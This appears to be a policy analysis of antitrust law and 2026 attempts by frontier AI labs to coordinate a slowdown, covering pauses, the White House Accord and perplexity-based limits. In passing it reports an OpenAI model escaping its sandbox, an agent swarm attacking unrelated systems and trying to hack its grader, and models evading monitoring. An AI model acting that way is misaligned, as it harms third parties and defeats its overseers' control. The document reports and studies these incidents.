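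Suppose A offers to slow down if B does, and B says nothing. Section 1 doesn't apply without an agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can still act against "unfair methods of competition". On a public call with investors, Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, offered to end a price war if its only rival did too. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis for inviting the rival to collude, and Valassis settled. Its offer was about prices, not safety, but it had the same form as a conditional commitment.

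If B publicly accepts A's offer, the two announcements look very much like an agreement, and making them in public doesn't seem to change that. A lawsuit filed in California on September 18, 2026 takes this argument further. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of paying customers across the country. They argue that the labs mostly made their agreement on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed it (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs don't object to a lab that slows down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), but they do object to competitors who "decide among themselves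 that competition is too dangerous" (complaint quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives committed their companies to something, and praising an essay doesn't show that they accepted a limit. The case would be much stronger if the labs had named a threshold and a date. Labs that followed the advice to make their conditional commitments precise would supply that evidence.

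A court may also ask whether a lab acted against its own interests. The appeals court in the Atlantic City case gave weight to allegations that the casinos had done so. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab loses money by holding back, no matter what its rivals do, so its restraint looks like part of a deal. In the assurance game, a lab that sees its rivals holding back does better by holding back too, so it can more plausibly argue that it decided alone. Labs that believe racing would ruin them may therefore have a better defence, if their internal documents match their public statements.

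The European Union is probably riskier for public signalling. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing algorithms, that EU officials don't have to show a formal agreement, only that companies coordinated their behaviour in practice or exchanged information. EU rules are more favourable to joint research, on the expectation that it will bring technical progress. But a pause is meant to delay some of that progress, and Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's top antitrust enforcer sees competition as a way to reduce AI risk.

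### What labs may tell each other

Labs can share much more about safety than about their plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information about cyber threats. Congress went further in 2015 by exempting such sharing from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that warnings about model vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents are similar to cyber threat information, while discussions of release dates, investment in training and the pace of development are much closer to what the law forbids.

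Suppose lab A discovers a trick that gets past its own safeguards and tells lab B how to block it. B's models become safer, and the labs compete as hard as before. If A instead tells B that it won't release a new model until March, B knows it can take its time until then, and customers lose out even if neither lab has promised anything.

A conditional commitment depends most on information about labs' capability levels and pace of development, which is legally the riskiest information to exchange. An embedded evaluator could keep competitors from seeing each other's plans, but the agreed limit would still restrict output.

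Shared safety tests can also keep rivals out of the market. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a lab that helps set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. The risk is greatest for companies that had no part in writing the test. Letting smaller developers help write the tests, and choosing tests that any of them could afford to run, would make it harder to use safety as a barrier.

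### Guidance, safe harbours and new laws

The Justice Department and the FTC used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for agreements they were unlikely to challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*) and opened a joint inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. The comment period closed in May, and AI Central reported in July that the agencies had not issued anything.

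Several submissions to the inquiry sought protection for safety work between AI labs. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, recommended a safe harbour for research collaborations below a 25% market-share threshold. This would help two small labs test models together. It would presumably not protect a pause, because a pause needs all the leading labs and their combined share would be far above 25%.

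For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Some considered existing law sufficient. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives.

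A lab that doesn't want to wait for general guidance can ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of a specific plan. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Woodward was also considering updating the 2014 statement on cyber threats. However, guidance and reviews only describe what the agencies intend to do. Judges may find them persuasive, but customers and states can still sue.

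Congress could offer firmer protection in three ways:

- It could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law guarantees the rule of reason for joint research, and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. They would have to be temporary, transparent and open to review.
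- It could exempt the sharing of information about AI dangers, as it did for cyber threats. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed this for loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that their proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. It would let labs warn each other, but not agree to stop.
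- It could require labs to stop at specified thresholds. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors.

A legal duty would also remove the need for a decentralised agreement, at least inside the United States. But the proposals under discussion wouldn't produce the matching pause that Alaga and Schuett describe. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model could foreseeably cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in the near future. The department would apparently have to make that case for each model separately, so one lab's failed test would not stop the others. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing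 catastrophe* (2026) reports that a separate Senate proposal would require companies to take reasonable precautions, but that Trump suggested in September he wouldn't sign new AI rules.

As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have issued antitrust guidance on AI safety. The Justice Department published a memo about AI on December 3, but it concerns how companies prevent and report misconduct (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The White House accord of September probably doesn't help labs either, because it is voluntary and only a binding requirement would give them the defence that they were obeying the law.

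### Whether labs need an exemption

Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law prevents useful cooperation even when that cooperation would be legal. A general counsel who expects years of litigation may advise against a project even if the lab would probably win in court. Felstead suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. The labs could have had other reasons, such as protecting their secrets, so this is weak evidence that the law stopped them from doing more.

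Amodei asked the government in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin its safety work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Those talks appear to have been about cooperating on safety rather than slowing down, so Altman and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. OpenAI may not need a waiver for such cooperation but could still need one to agree on a pause.

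The companies' critics doubt that the request is really about safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is suspicious of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time, because the regulations could keep out new competitors. A pause puts labs at a disadvantage if newcomers are free to catch up, but if regulation also keeps newcomers out, the pause could protect the labs' lead and save them money.

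Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that companies can already cooperate legitimately on safety and don't need to coordinate to make their own products safe. The second claim is true of dangers that one lab can fix by itself, but it doesn't address Anthropic's worry that a careful lab will lose its influence if it pauses while others continue.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators in October for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A business review of one specific scheme, rather than the general idea of a slowdown, would better test both sides' claims. The labs would have to specify the trigger, the auditor and the rules for ending the pause, and the Justice Department would have to consider whether it would challenge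 the scheme.

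## The attempt to coordinate in 2026

By early December 2026, no lab seems to have taken such a scheme to the Justice Department, although the labs' leaders had spent six months calling for a slowdown, announcing pauses and proposing limits. The useful questions about each of these steps are who promised something, on what condition, and who could check.

### The June offer

In Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, published on June 4, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Favaro and Clark expected this automation to lead towards recursive self-improvement. They wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could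 soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if other companies near the frontier verifiably did the same.

No rival appears to have accepted Anthropic's offer. A company that wanted to would have needed to know which labs counted as near the frontier, what they had to stop doing and what proof Anthropic would believe. Such proof is hard to provide when the work runs on enormous computing systems that only the owner can inspect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agrees with the warning but argues that Anthropic understated how hard the technology would be to control.

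On July 28, employees of frontier labs published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase that Amodei later used for his own plan. Employees can pressure a company but can't commit it to a limit, so the letter contained no commitment for other labs to match.

### OpenAI's August pause and Amodei's plan

OpenAI was the first lab to pause any training. In August, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios reported that the pause was two weeks long and covered some reinforcement learning.

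*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, September 11, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a training run can free chips for customers, so a lab short of computing power may give up less by pausing than it seems to.

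The next day, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some at Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own.

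Amodei's plan had three steps, of which Anthropic could take only one by itself:

| Step | What it involves | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents | Nothing. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of others |
| Coordination within democracies | Frontier labs set common safety standards and limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Other labs, and government help where the law gets in the way |
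| Global coordination | Democratic governments negotiate with authoritarian ones | Those governments, and some way to verify what they do |

The first step doesn't slow anyone down. Amodei called it the key to verifying any later promise about pace, so it partly answers the question of proof that the June offer left open. The slowdown comes in the second step, and Anthropic did not promise to take that step if a particular rival agreed.

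### What the other leaders agreed to

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, adds that Altman backed safety evaluations, auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. Altman also worried about a few companies or people holding all the power. He agreed with the first step and the general aim of the second, but did not specify a speed or a date.

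*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk also responded favourably. The subscribers who sued four labs that month listed Google's leaders among the essay's endorsers. But a favourable response commits a company to very little. Google later released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) includes these details in a collection of hostile reactions to Amodei.

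*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the move as a rare moment of agreement between the major labs and warned that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate. The labs agreed that they should slow down, but they still had to agree on how much.

OpenAI soon paused again, from September 20 to October 1. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In November, OpenAI gave these dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* and said its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. It has since described the pause as a competitive sacrifice.

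Neither pause depended on what rivals did, and no rival appears to have matched either one. This doesn't show that conditional commitments fail, because OpenAI never said it would continue the pause if others joined. Both pauses began after something had gone wrong and lasted two weeks or less. They were more like closing a factory floor after an accident than agreeing to a speed limit. But they do show that a frontier lab can stop its most valuable work at short notice and survive commercially.

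### What six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only document of 2026 that the main American labs all signed. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it with Trump on September 29. Mint describes it as relying mainly on self-regulation, with four layers of oversight. According to Altman, the labs agreed to set standards and best practices for making their systems safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the Accord also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators.

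The duties were given deadlines on December 3. According to Reuters, the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. (Reuters lists SpaceX as the sixth company because xAI is now part of it.) The auditors may therefore start up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Each company also hires its own auditors, so a lab that wants to rely on a rival's audit will need to know who did it and what they were allowed to see.

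Still, this is more checking than the labs had before, and it applies to companies that had shown little interest in it. But the Accord sets no penalties or limits on the speed of development, so a company that misses a deadline risks little beyond embarrassment and the president's displeasure. In Gan's model, audits alone don't end the race.

### OpenAI proposes a limit

On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) tried to supply the missing limit by proposing common limits tied to progress in monitoring AI. The proposal relies partly on perplexity.

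To measure capability, Pachocki would start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model reads a text it has never seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. The first two columns below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and the last converts each loss to the typical probability the model gives to the right token, assuming natural logarithms:

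| | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Models with slightly different losses can evidently differ greatly in what they can do. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will come next, and argues that this is why loss is an attractive measure. A test for biological weapons can only detect whether a model can help with biological weapons, whereas a limit on loss would apply before anyone had thought of the right test.

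Mint points out that Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it would start. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and OpenAI hasn't promised to stop before it. Pachocki's example of what would let labs continue is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. As of November 24, there was no report of any other developer accepting the idea.

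Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, found a problem with comparing labs by their loss per token. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models predict a passage equally well, so the total of −log *p* is 90 for both. A lab that splits the passage into 100 tokens gets a loss of 0.90, while a lab that splits it into 130 gets 0.69, which would put it inside Pachocki's range. Three people associated with OpenAI replied that this is easy to adjust for and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal yet. They are right that the adjustment is easy, since labs could divide by the number of characters instead. Davidmanheim objects that a lab acting in good faith shouldn't leave it to its rivals to explain why a rule is unfair to them.

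### Anthropic's counterproposal

Anthropic responded on December 4, when Kaplan published the company's loss curve. Two rivals have now disclosed the same kind of secret within two weeks, though no agreement required them to. It is the clearest case all year of one lab going first and another following.

But Kaplan would not use loss alone as the limit, since it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures for OpenAI's older models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

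| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's models have the same pattern, with three versions of Claude Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already noticed something similar in OpenAI's graph. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart but differ little in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

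A limit on pretraining alone could also make things worse by giving labs a reason to put even more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score rather than do what people want. Labs might manipulate the measure too. In a comment under Davidmanheim's post, Stein-Perlman wrote that a lab could surely raise its perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage. An embedded evaluator who could see the training data would have some chance of noticing such sabotage.

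Stein-Perlman's other objection applies to any limit on finished models. While labs wait at the limit, their researchers keep finding better methods, so models could jump far past it as soon as the agreement ended or someone stole the methods. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power used for research, or require a delay before labs use a new model.

ITHome reports that Kaplan would instead combine scores on capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded auditors, and a wait before a new model helps develop its successor. This combination would be harder to game but also harder to agree on, because each measure needs its own threshold. The labs may also disagree about the exit condition. Kaplan accepts that better-trained models can do more reasoning without writing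 it down, but thinks labs can still catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox, by also making separate monitoring models stronger.

Pachocki's idea has support outside OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible pacing arrangements. The disagreement with Kaplan looks solvable, since Pachocki wrote "perplexity and other measurements" from the beginning. The two companies could use loss as an early warning and capability tests for the limit itself, though they would still have to choose the numerical thresholds.

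### What Anthropic does without waiting

By then, Anthropic had already postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay on November 30. No incident had prompted it, and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

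Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and he expects it to recover some of the lost time. In September he had hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, so the delay matters more as an example to other labs than for the time it gains.

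Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before a new model that advances the frontier may work on future models, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier lab. Suppose that a lab produces such a model every ten weeks and can't start the next one until the latest is allowed to help. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 20%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 86% to 129%. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

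The 14-day rule partly meets an objection from June. Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, who proposed that the lab with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else may. Howard complained that Anthropic was doing the reverse, keeping the strongest model for its own research and holding others back. The rule makes Anthropic go without its best model for two weeks, which is far less than Howard proposed. He expected the frontier to stop advancing under his proposal, but a second lab could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, and the frontier would then advance again.

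An embedded evaluator could check that a lab had observed a waiting period without judging how dangerous the model is, because the lab's computer logs record when the model finished training and when it first ran on a research task. Labs could still argue about which models "advance the frontier" and which tasks count as safety work.

Anthropic attached no condition to any of these steps, so they are unilateral restraint. Amodei hopes other companies will copy them through what the November essay calls a "Race to the Top". Job candidates choose the company with the better safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. This may well work for evaluators and risk reports, which are a small burden on a lab. It is less likely to work for a delay, because a rival that also delays gives up part of what it hoped to gain from Anthropic's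 delay. Amodei seems to accept this, and proposes a law to cover what companies would not copy voluntarily. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before making their models more capable.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Republic World quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

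If OpenAI meant this as a promise, it would be an unusually strong one, because it would apply even if a rival went ahead. But Altman and Brockman gave no number for the first limit and didn't say who would judge the safeguards. They suggested perplexity as one measure and called it the closest thing to an IQ for models. They also wanted labs to keep competing while developing common standards.

The two companies published on the same day. Both want successive thresholds, and both want a lab to prove its safeguards before it crosses one. Amodei now puts more weight on legislation to set the thresholds, while OpenAI puts more weight on an industry standard. Neither company wrote that it would hold at a given level if the other did.

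In early December they did act together on a narrower problem. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, they said they were withholding their methods and had restricted access to the findings. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others joined them in urging a fast move to newer encryption. This was a much easier case than pacing because the danger was specific, every company depended on the same encryption, and neither lab would fall behind by keeping quiet. It suggests that labs can agree on restraint quickly when they see the same danger and neither expects to lose by holding back.

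### Who gains from a slowdown

Many critics suspect that the leading labs want a slowdown because they are ahead. If every lab slows by the same amount, the order stays the same. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed the slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, distrusts the legislative version because the richest labs could help write rules that only they can afford to follow, which would shut everyone else out.

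Anthropic's timing added to the suspicion, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for an industry-wide slowdown in June (Fortune, 2026). Warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to improve itself is also a way to advertise it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a Chinese academic commentary, pointed out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for the offering only days before the call, at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

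Anthropic's conduct since then fits this theory only partly. It raised $81.3 billion on November 19 and announced the delay to its next model 11 days later, when its new shareholders could already sell. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have had no reason to delay its own model, but Anthropic announced the delay after it had the money. Outsiders can't determine Anthropic's motive, and an agreement wouldn't require them to. A rival needs to know whether Anthropic is keeping to a limit, which an evaluator can check, and whether the limit is fair to both companies, which the rival can judge for itself.

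### Critics who want more

Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects a ban and even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

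Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Anthropic sets an example for other labs by staying near the frontier, which speeds up the whole field. If the practices that others copy aren't good enough, setting the example doesn't justify the extra speed. This criticism also applies to voluntary agreements in general, because every lab could keep a shared commitment whose limit is too lax to prevent a disaster.

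### Washington and Beijing

Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, the Associated Press reported. By November he was willing to accept guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, but he told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His opposition makes Amodei's proposed law less likely soon. It also weakens a voluntary agreement, because companies often limit themselves to avoid stricter government rules.

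China's government has dealt with Washington rather than with the labs. In September it agreed with the White House on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. A hotline can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. If the required lead keeps growing, American labs will never be far enough ahead to slow down. A conditional commitment that makes an exception for foreign competition would need to specify the lead in months and who measures it.

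### Competitors outside the agreement

The closest competitors outside the Accord are the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Neither Amazon nor Kimi's developer signed the Accord.

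Other estimates of the gap are larger. One commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) compared scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 23 with a score that an American model had first beaten exactly six months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China as a whole six to seven months behind. The choice of benchmarks explains some of the difference between these estimates. Comparisons of public models also leave out the stronger models that American labs have not released.

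If followers kept going at full speed, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, or a quarter of a six-month one. A three-month pause could use up all of the shorter lead. Abu Baker concludes that American labs can slow down for about a month without an international agreement, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google need to coordinate.

If the leading labs slowed down, their followers probably would too, because they depend on the leaders. They train on the answers of American models, copy methods that the leaders have shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who rides behind another to save energy, and estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. If following is worth six months, and American labs held each new model back for an extra six months before release,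 Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

This works best for delayed releases. When labs limit their computing power or their use of AI in research, they advance more slowly, and ChinaTalk expects them to lose much of their lead, though probably not all of it. OpenAI's pauses interrupted training but left its public models available, so followers could still learn from them. Anthropic is now delaying both training and release, which gives followers less to learn from.

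The gap matters differently for misuse. If the frontier labs all refuse to release a model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and an open-weight developer reaches the same ability three months later, the labs' restraint has given defenders three months to prepare. That may be worth having, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The danger of losing control of the most advanced systems depends less on the laggards at first, because they don't have those systems yet.

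### What a rival could match today

As of December 5, 2026, no frontier lab appears to have published a numerical threshold, a trigger and a list of the rivals whose matching would bind it. Several documents contain some of these:

| | Number | Trigger | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June offer | None | Others verifiably slow down | Those near the frontier |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | AI doubles the pace of progress | Strong evidence that competitors can contain catastrophic risk | Every competitor that has such a model or soon will |
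| Pachocki's common limits | None so far | Labs reach the limit, and stay there until monitoring improves | All frontier developers |
| White House Accord | None for speed or capability | None | Six, by name |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | A new model advances the frontier | None |

Anthropic's scaling policy comes closest to a conditional commitment, but Anthropic decides which competitors count and whether their evidence is strong enough. So a competitor could build excellent safeguards without knowing whether this obliged Anthropic to do anything. The Accord names the companies but doesn't set a limit for them to match.

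Anthropic said in September that it would expect its published measures of pace to change if labs coordinated, so they could help show whether an agreement was working. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published their loss curves. Neither company has yet named a level at which it would stop if the other did, but either could now name one, together with the capability tests that Kaplan wants, and ask an evaluator with access to both companies to confirm it.
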